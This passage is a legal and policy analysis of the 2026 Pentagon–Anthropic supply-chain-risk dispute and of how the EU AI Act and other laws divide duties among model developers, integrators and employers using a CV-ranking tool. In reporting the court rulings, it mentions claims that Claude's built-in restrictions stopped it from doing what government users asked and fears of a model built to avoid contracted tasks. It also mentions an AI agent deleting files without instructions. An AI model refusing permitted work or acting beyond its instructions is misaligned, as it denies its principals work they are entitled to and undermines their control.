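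On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then told its departments to remove the company's products within 180 days.

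The government argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. A Pentagon memorandum described Claude as a black box controlled by a "hostile party" that might disable or alter it during a war. Officials also complained that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the military called to request them in real time. Thayer (2026) made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thought the military could not base its plans on a critical supplier that reserved control over lawful uses.

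Anthropic replied that it had no such control. After supplying a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, change or shut down the model, or see the prompts. The military and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 of the US military code, the law at issue, allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. By the time of the ruling, the government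 had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin also found that section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

On 25 September a federal appeals panel in the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential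 contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build a model to avoid tasks the contract allowed. This was the majority's main worry, and it applies to the next version of Claude, since Anthropic cannot alter one it has delivered. The Pentagon can test a new version before using it, and Lin observed that the government had not explained why such tests would be inadequate. The worry has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but it applies to every developer whose model the Pentagon cannot inspect. Anthropic's refusal to sign was stronger evidence that it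 would state its objections openly in a negotiation than that it would hide restrictions in a model.

The sudden shutdown described in the Pentagon's memorandum is unlikely for a model already running on military systems. It is a more realistic worry for ordinary API customers, because the developer or the host can suspend their access.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same panel or with all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour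 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What a buyer can demand after the two rulings

Because the two rulings concern different laws, both can stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. Other agencies no longer have to follow the president's order to stop using Claude.

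Neither ruling requires Anthropic to permit all lawful uses or the Pentagon to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes. Lin stated that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The rulings also do not settle whether Hegseth could have carried out his other threat, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms.

Courts disagree on how much more a government buyer may do than stop buying from a developer. If the D.C. ruling stands, a developer that refuses a contract term can lose sales both to the Pentagon and to other firms working on Pentagon contracts. In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, it described the harm as "a relatively contained risk" to one company's finances (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). Anthropic says the designation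 has cost it billions of dollars (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The effect may spread beyond military work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. An integrator that sold CV tools to both a defence contractor and the retailer might switch both to another model, because running two versions costs more. The retailer would then get a different model because of a dispute it had no part in. It has no comparable power. It can cancel its own subscription, but it cannot stop the integrator's other clients from buying the tool.

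The Pentagon used its bargaining power to remove safety terms, so a strong buyer does not always make a product safer. Anthropic had a better case on weapons than on surveillance. A developer knows a good deal about where its model fails, and the Pentagon could have tested Claude to check the claim that it was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Legislators should decide how much surveillance a democracy allows, and Anthropic's own complaint that the law had fallen behind was a reason for Congress to act. Until it does, a contract may be the only place to set a stricter limit.

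Such a limit would still have been hard for Anthropic to enforce, because it had no technical means of doing so and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Anthropic would have had to rely on the military, its contractors or a leak to learn of a breach.

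## How laws divide duties between developers, integrators and deployers

Unlike a contract, a statute can impose duties on every firm in the chain, so legislators have to decide which duties each firm has. If they place most duties on the firms closest to the applicant, those firms may be responsible for things that only the firm that holds the model's weights can check.

### The three layers of the EU's AI Act

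The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models. An AI system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists or for certain regulated products. The listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the CV tool is high-risk even though the model it runs on is not classified that way.

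Under the EU AI Act, the developer must document the model, give integrators information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties do not include testing how well the model ranks CVs.

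The integrator is responsible for the system and has the heaviest duties. Before selling the system, it must set up a process for managing risks, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements, and register the system in an EU database. For hiring software, the integrator does the assessment itself, and no outside body has to confirm the result.

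The integrator can do much of this through an API. It can log every request and score, compare the scores with expert judgments, and design a screen that lets a recruiter override the ranking. The rules on data are harder to apply. If developing a high-risk system involves training a model, the training, validation and testing data must all meet quality criteria; otherwise, only the testing data must. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this distinction but left unclear which rule applies to a tool built on someone else's trained model. If the criteria extended to the developer's training data, the integrator would have to vouch for a vast collection of documents it has never seen. It seems more sensible to limit its duty to the CVs it uses for testing and any it uses for fine-tuning.

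The Omnibus also lets deployers rely on the Act to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do so. Other data, including invented CVs, must be inadequate for the purpose, and no other party may receive the sensitive data. The second condition is hard to meet for a tool that sends every CV to a developer or a host. The integrator could keep a list of applicants' ethnicities on its own servers, send the CVs without it and then compare the scores by ethnicity. But the CVs themselves may still reveal sensitive data, such as an applicant's religion if they mention volunteering at a mosque.

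The retailer is responsible for how it uses the tool. Under Article 26, it must follow the integrator's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it. It must check that the data it controls suits the purpose, watch for problems, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and inform its staff and their representatives before introducing one in the workplace. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must stop using the tool and notify the integrator and the authorities.

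The retailer can do all of this without the weights, although its overseer can reject a score without learning what caused it. OpenAI keeps logs for only 30 days, short of the six months needed, so the integrator and the retailer have to store their own.

### Why the integrator counts as a provider

Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, a firm that makes an existing AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider of the new high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this to a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system it reaches through an API. The company becomes the provider because it decided to use the system for recruitment, even though it made no technical change to the system.

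Article 25 is written for an integrator that started from a finished system, such as a general chatbot. If the developer sold the integrator only a model, the integrator has built a new system and is its provider under the Act's ordinary definition. Either way, the integrator must carry out the conformity assessment. The difference mainly affects what help the integrator can demand, because a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system is exempt from one of the Act's duties to cooperate.

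There is a good case for this allocation, because the integrator writes the scoring criteria, decides what the model sees and advertises the tool to employers, while the developer may not know that the tool exists. But Cobbe and colleagues' worry about shielding the companies that designed and trained the model applies here. If the model scores older applicants lower because of something it learned in training, the integrator can detect the pattern, adjust its prompt and test again, but it cannot remove the cause. If the adjustments fail, it can comply only by changing models or withdrawing the tool.

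### When the retailer becomes a provider too

A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on the tool or substantially modifying it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new assessment, and whoever made the change is responsible for it.

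In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance records and adding a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes to the tool's purpose, data and functions probably make the retailer a provider.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to every vacancy, including head-office jobs. It might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Schnurr argues that how each change is classified depends largely on what the first assessment covered.

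This gives the integrator a reason to consider its customers' settings in advance. If it offers any cut-off from 40 to 80 but tests only 60, a retailer that chooses 75 may be outside the assessment without knowing it. Testing the full range costs the integrator more, but customers then don't have to work out whether the assessment covers their setting. This arrangement is also better because the integrator has the test data, which most retailers lack.

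Under the Commission's guidance on EU product law, known as the Blue Guide, a firm that needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect. A provider can also plan certain changes in the first assessment, including those a system makes as it continues to learn, so that they do not count as substantial later. Schnurr wants routine updates left outside the rule, but also suggests periodic checks on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Without these checks, a firm could turn a tool for shop assistants into one for store managers through a year of minor adjustments, none of which triggered a new assessment.

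### HR staff who use a general assistant

Many employers give all their staff a general-purpose assistant instead of buying a hiring tool. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company does this and still ranks candidates manually. Its recruiters use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the employer the provider of a high-risk system.

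With a low threshold, the employer would need a conformity assessment for an assistant it did not build, with no earlier assessment to start from. Thousands of employers could be in this position because their staff typed a few requests. But a high threshold would let an employer avoid the Act by replacing its CV tool with a chatbot.

The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, including tasks that only prepare for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons and register the system, and an authority can overrule the provider. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their performance at work. A summary that shortens each CV under the same headings could qualify. A table that marks one candidate as stronger on leadership probably could not,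 since it evaluates people even without a score. The employer could tell its recruiters to produce only summaries of the first kind, but someone would have to check that they do.

Assistants that act on their own are even harder to classify. A manager might ask one to fill a vacancy, and it might screen the applications without anyone having chosen to deploy a recruitment system. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this case because it depends on someone changing the system's purpose. He asks for guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act's model rules. Until the Office provides it, employers can reduce their legal risk by blocking the assistant's access to job applications.

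### When fine-tuning makes a customer a model provider

A customer that fine-tunes a model changes the model itself, so it could become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Customers rarely know how much computation was used to train the original model, so the guidelines supply a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. Suppose the integrator fine-tunes on 20,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them five times, for a total of 100 million tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token. For a model with a trillion parameters, the total is about 6 × 10^20 calculations,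 or roughly 1/5,500 of the threshold. The integrator cannot measure the computation because the training runs on the developer's servers, but it doesn't need to when the estimate is this far below the threshold.

A customer above the threshold would have to document its modification and the data it used, and would have further duties if the model posed a systemic risk. Models that a firm uses only internally are exempt, unless the use affects people's rights. A retailer that retrained a model past the threshold for its own hiring would therefore not be exempt.

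The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures computation, which is a poor guide to harm. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand past hiring decisions that favoured men could make its scores more biased against women while using very little computation. The rules for high-risk systems cover that danger, since fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification of the CV tool however little computation it takes.

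### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

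The delay covers Articles 25 and 26 of the Act, so the duties described above do not yet bind the integrator or the retailer. Both must already support their staff's AI literacy, although since the Omnibus they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. The developer's duties for new models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. The developer therefore faces enforcement first, although it is the firm furthest from the applicants and its duties have little to do with hiring.

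If the integrator sells the first copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same design afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. A retailer that subscribes in 2029 could therefore be using a tool that has never had a conformity assessment. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

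This exemption helps API customers less than it helps firms that hold their own model weights, which can leave a design unchanged for a decade. An integrator that relies on an API must find a new model when the developer retires the old one, and if the replacement counts as a significant design change, the tool loses its exemption.

### Who enforces against whom

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, supervise most systems and the firms that use them. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of a system when the same company or corporate group supplies both the model and the system. The AI Office also has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

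| Arrangement | Supervisor of the tool's provider | Supervisor of the employer using it |
|---|---|---|
| A software firm builds the CV tool on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
| A developer sells a CV tool built on its own model | AI Office | National authority |
| A developer uses its own CV tool to hire its own staff | AI Office | AI Office |
| A very large online platform includes a CV tool for recruiters | AI Office | National authority |

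Exceptions to the AI Office's sole charge include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, but not AI in hiring. National authorities supervise the excepted systems instead, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

An investigation of the CV tool could therefore involve two levels of government. Suppose a national authority finds that the tool marks down applicants with foreign names and suspects that the model is the cause. The authority has power over the integrator, which doesn't have the model's weights, while the AI Office supervises the developer. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. Where the AI Office has sole charge of the system, a national authority that suspects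 a breach can ask it to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A software firm with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000, and a retailer with a turnover of €1 billion up to €30 million. The retailer has fewer duties but faces a larger possible fine, so it has reason to ask the integrator for evidence before subscribing.

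### Colorado's duties for developers and deployers

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reports that the developer xAI sued over the old law and that the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to inform people and keep records.

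The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences important decisions, including hiring. Ranking and scoring count if they affect the outcome and are more than a trivial factor. Anyone who sells such a tool is a "developer" under the law, including the software firm. The firm must give the retailer instructions for human review and a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limits and, "to the extent known", the kinds of training data. It must also report important updates and keep its records for three years.

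The retailer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain what part the tool played and how to request further details, including the tool's name, version and maker. It must provide those details only as far as the software firm has supplied them. An applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

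These qualifications spare API customers most of the duties they could not fulfil. The exception is human review, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". The integrator can list the criteria in its system prompt and report its test results, but it cannot see which parts of a CV produced a particular score. If courts accept the stated criteria as the principal factors, the duty is easy to meet but the reviewer learns little. A stricter reading would require information that nobody without access to the model could provide, and perhaps not even the company that trained it.

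The company that trained the model may have no duties, because a supplier of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed, documented or contracted that component for such decisions. It does not count if someone built the component into the tool without the supplier's actual knowledge. A company that sells a general API and does not ask how customers use it could claim this exclusion. But the integrator could argue that a usage policy setting conditions for ranking candidates documents the model for that use.

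The law is clearer than the AI Act about staff who use a general assistant. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, provided they do not produce a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. An employer would fall under the law if a recruiter asked the assistant for the five best candidates, but not if the recruiter asked only for a summary of each CV.

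When an applicant sues for discrimination under existing state law, the court divides fault between the tool's maker and its user. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself, so a clause requiring the maker to indemnify the retailer for the retailer's own misuse of the tool would be void. Enforcement of the new duties is weaker. Only the attorney general, not applicants, can act on a breach, and until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation. If the retailer sent no explanation to 1,000 rejected applicants and each omission counted separately, penalties could reach $20 million. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

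The detailed rules were late as well. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August and issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final version only shortly before they had to comply. Crenshaw also pointed out that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind later decisions. The Chamber wanted businesses to have at least twelve months after publication to comply.

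California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply only to businesses that the privacy law covers, and only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A retailer whose recruiters study every CV could therefore fall outside California's rules and still have duties in Colorado.

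### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also separates firms that develop AI from firms that build products and services with it. The Act classes AI that significantly affects people's rights, including in hiring, as high-impact. The integrator would need a risk management plan, human oversight, and a way to explain the tool's results, its main criteria and the data behind it. The duty to explain applies only as far as is technically possible, which should protect a firm that cannot see inside the model. The retailer is probably only a user under this law, with far fewer duties than it has in the EU. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose none for at least the first year.

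China sets lighter entry requirements for API customers than for model developers. A company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a safety assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. A service that calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. The service must display the model's name and filing number so that users can see which model it uses. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 filings, and local offices had registered 105 services that called filed models.

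This means a small firm does not have to prove the safety of a model it cannot inspect, and the regulator does not have to assess the same model many times. But the assessment mostly covers unlawful content and provides little evidence of whether the model is suitable for a particular job. The CV tool might not need registration if only businesses use it, since the rules cover services for the public.

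One duty in Chinese law is poorly suited to API customers. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop it, report it and correct the problem by measures such as training the model further. A firm that uses someone else's model through an API can add a filter or change its prompt, but only the developer can retrain the model. The words "such as" allow the firm to use those measures instead, if the regulator accepts them.

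### Laws aimed only at the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

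Neither law imposes duties on an ordinary API customer. The integrator gains a little from the published reports, which must state a model's intended uses and restrictions. The applicants gain almost nothing, because unfair rejections by one retailer would do far too little harm to count as a catastrophic risk. California defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

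Three proposals in the US Congress also concentrate on developers, and none was law on 4 December 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the duties Colorado imposes would still apply. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

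The proposals would require companies that can examine a model to prove it safe, and would not ask integrators for evidence they cannot get. An integrator could still lose access to a model if the government blocked it. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help someone whose files an AI agent deleted without instructions, but if an integrator asked a model to score CVs, a court might not regard an unfairly low score as unintended.

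## Legal rights to information from the developer

An integrator cannot inspect the model, but EU law entitles it to some information from the developer. Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build on them. From 2 December 2027, Article 25(4) will also require a written agreement between the maker of a hiring tool and its suppliers. If the integrator started from a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, it will be able to use Article 25(2) to demand cooperation from that system's supplier. Neither the retailer nor the applicants have any of these rights, and the retailer relies on the integrator's instructions.

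### The documentation every integrator can get

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the duty to provide documentation covers any firm that intends to integrate the model into an AI system. The firm can therefore ask for the documentation before it chooses a model, without a contract with the developer. The documentation must give the firm a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

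*Annex XII* of the EU's AI Act lists the minimum information that developers must give integrators, the companies that build a model into their own products. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, turns this list into a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. The template marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Developers should give integrators the items marked for them without waiting for a request, but the authorities have to ask for theirs.

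| Annex XII item | What the form gives an integrator | Use for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | About 200 words on intended or restricted uses, and up to 300 on suitable or unsuitable systems | May show whether the developer rules out hiring |
| Acceptable use policy | A link or a copy | Gives the conditions for ranking candidates |
| Release date and distribution methods | Dates and a list of channels | Little |
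| Interaction with other hardware and software, software versions, means of integration | About 100 words each on integration, hardware and software | Helps the programmers |
| Architecture and number of parameters | About 20 words, and a size range such as "more than a trillion" | None |
| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | The formats and limits | Shows whether a long CV will fit |
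| Licence | The type of licence or terms of service | Sets out the right to use the model |
| Training, testing and validation data | Tick boxes for type and source, and about 300 words on how the developer processed the data | Shows, for example, that the developer used web pages and user data |

The form gives integrators a size range, although Annex XII calls for the number of parameters. That makes no difference to a hiring tool, but other omissions are more serious. The form reserves for the authorities the developer's measures against bias in the training data and the description of the countries, languages and subjects that the data covers. It shows integrators how long a CV the model can accept, but not how well the model judges CVs, because it has no field for accuracy or test results. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to document their evaluation results, but only for the AI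 Office and national authorities.

In the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to answer integrators' requests for further information within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances. The information must be necessary for the integrator to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the developer may still protect its trade secrets. For example, if an integrator asked whether the developer had tested how an applicant's name affects a score, the developer might confirm that it had but keep the results confidential.

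Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on sale, which could help the integrator show what the developer had told it when it built the tool. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the large developers that had not signed the Code as of January 2026. The law still binds them, but they have not promised to reply within 14 days.

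Developers vary widely in how much they publish voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure, covering how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

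The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and the use and effects of their models after release. An integrator would want to know about the data and the effects before choosing a model for use in hiring. The index counts only public information, so a developer with a low score may tell its customers more in private. But an integrator can compare private answers only after it has asked several developers and waited for their replies.

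### What the Omnibus changed in Article 25

The Digital Omnibus made the duties in Article 25 more specific and introduced fines for breaching them. The change came from the European Parliament. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to model developers and make breaches punishable.

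Article 25(2) already required the supplier of a finished system to give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access. The European Parliament and Council added that, where relevant, this help must include enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. If the integrator had built its CV tool on a general chatbot, it could therefore ask the chatbot's supplier what failures it already knew about. "Targeted" access probably means something like a test account with higher usage limits, and is unlikely to include access to the model's weights.

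Article 25(4) covers suppliers of anything that goes into a high-risk system. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things they might supply, so a developer can no longer argue that it has no duty because it supplies only a model. Its agreement with the integrator must specify the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply fully with the Act. Because the new list in Article 25(2) does not apply here, an integrator that buys only a model through an API, as the CV firm does, has a vaguer right than one that adapted a finished chatbot.

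A developer with thousands of customers will probably add a standard annex to its terms and ask them all to accept it, since the agreement does not have to be individually negotiated. Schnurr argues that the parties may define the kind of help the supplier gives but may not waive the duty to help, and that what they agree must enable the integrator to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which a small integrator could compare with the developer's annex.

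The Omnibus also set the same maximum fines for breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) as for breaches of the other high-risk duties. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but Article 25(4) binds both parties to the agreement, so an integrator whose developer refuses to sign could also be in breach. A fair authority would consider who refused, so the integrator should keep any emails that show the refusal.

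It is less clear which authority would fine the developer. Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and a national authority supervises the CV tool. But the recitals to the European Union's Omnibus state that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. A developer facing a national fine could argue that only the Commission may act against it. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 and could settle the question in them.

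### Directly from each supplier or along the chain

Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the integrator. Each supplier could send it directly, or each firm could collect it from its own suppliers and pass it on. The wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct route, because it refers only to agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers.

The direct route fails when the integrator does not know a supplier or has no dealings with it. This may be the case with the developer if the integrator buys the model through Bedrock. A tool that acts as an agent adds more suppliers. It might look up an applicant's former employer through a search engine, and the search company would not know that it had contributed to a hiring decision. Schnurr thinks a written agreement is infeasible for a connection that exists only while the software is running.

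Schnurr therefore prefers the chain, in which the integrator would sign an agreement with AWS, and AWS would get what it needed from the developer. This saves paperwork, because if 500 integrators bought the same model through AWS, the developer could answer a common question once instead of 500 times. He also relies on a recital that refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests that the duty covers only what the integrator has added itself.

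But the chain has a gap where the integrator most needs help. Article 25(4) does not require the developer to answer AWS, because AWS is not the provider of the high-risk system. AWS could therefore truthfully tell the integrator that it has passed on everything it received, even if it received very little. Schnurr acknowledges that the exchange between the developer and AWS would depend on their contract and asks for guidance on it.

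Article 53(1)(b) partly fills the gap, because the developer must give the documentation to any firm that intends to build on its model, including firms that buy through a host. The best arrangement for the CV tool would be for the host to pass on routine documents and notices, and for the developer to have a contact for questions that only it can answer. Signatories to the Code already have to publish contact details for such requests.

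### How a developer can exclude high-risk uses

A supplier can avoid the duty in Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk system. The Omnibus kept this exemption and clarified that it covers cooperation as well as documents. A single sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore cancel all three new entitlements.

Article 25(4) contains no such exemption, but Schnurr would interpret it to include one. He would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about a particular use and had accepted it. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system. CERRE's paper had support from members including Microsoft and Apple, which would benefit from narrower duties. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

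The argument for letting suppliers opt out is reasonable. A company that sells a general mapping service should not have to prepare compliance files just because one customer uses the service in a hiring tool. Schnurr also warns that suppliers facing unclear or excessive demands might withdraw from high-risk uses such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

The argument is weaker for the developer of the CV tool's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set conditions for hiring uses in their policies. A developer that sets rules for a use and takes money from firms that engage in it has accepted that use. If the developer then added a general exclusion of high-risk systems to its terms, the terms would conflict with its policy, and under Schnurr's own test the exclusion should not relieve it of the duty.

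The integrator would be worse off if the developer's terms actually banned hiring tools. The ban would not entitle it to information, and it would have to stop selling the tool or break its contract. The integrator should check the terms before writing any code and, if they are unclear, get the developer's written acceptance of the use.

### What the CV-ranking firm would receive

Schnurr proposes information that suppliers might share for each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The table applies his proposals to the CV tool, assuming that the developer has signed the Code.

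| Purpose | What the integrator needs | Would it receive this? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The model's intended or restricted uses | Yes |
| Risk management | Risks to people's rights that the developer found, and its response | Only on request or by agreement |
| Risk management | The scope of the developer's tests | Only on request or by agreement |
| Data quality | The types and sources of the training data | Yes, in broad categories |
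| Data quality | Measures against bias in the training data | Not in the standard form |
| Accuracy | How well the model scores CVs, and for which groups it does worse | Not in the standard form, but the integrator can test this |
| Accuracy | Conditions that make the scores worse, such as CVs in two languages | Only on request or by agreement, though tests may reveal some |
| Monitoring | Updated documentation when the model changes | Yes |
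| Monitoring | Prompt warning of a newly discovered fault | Only by agreement |
| Monitoring | Logs kept by the developer | Only by agreement, but the integrator can log its own requests and answers |

The integrator would receive most of the information describing the model but little about its evaluation. It could argue that the standard form is not enough, because Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation that also enables the integrator to comply with the Act, and the Annex XII items are only a minimum. But the integrator has to guess what to ask for, because it doesn't know what the developer has left out.

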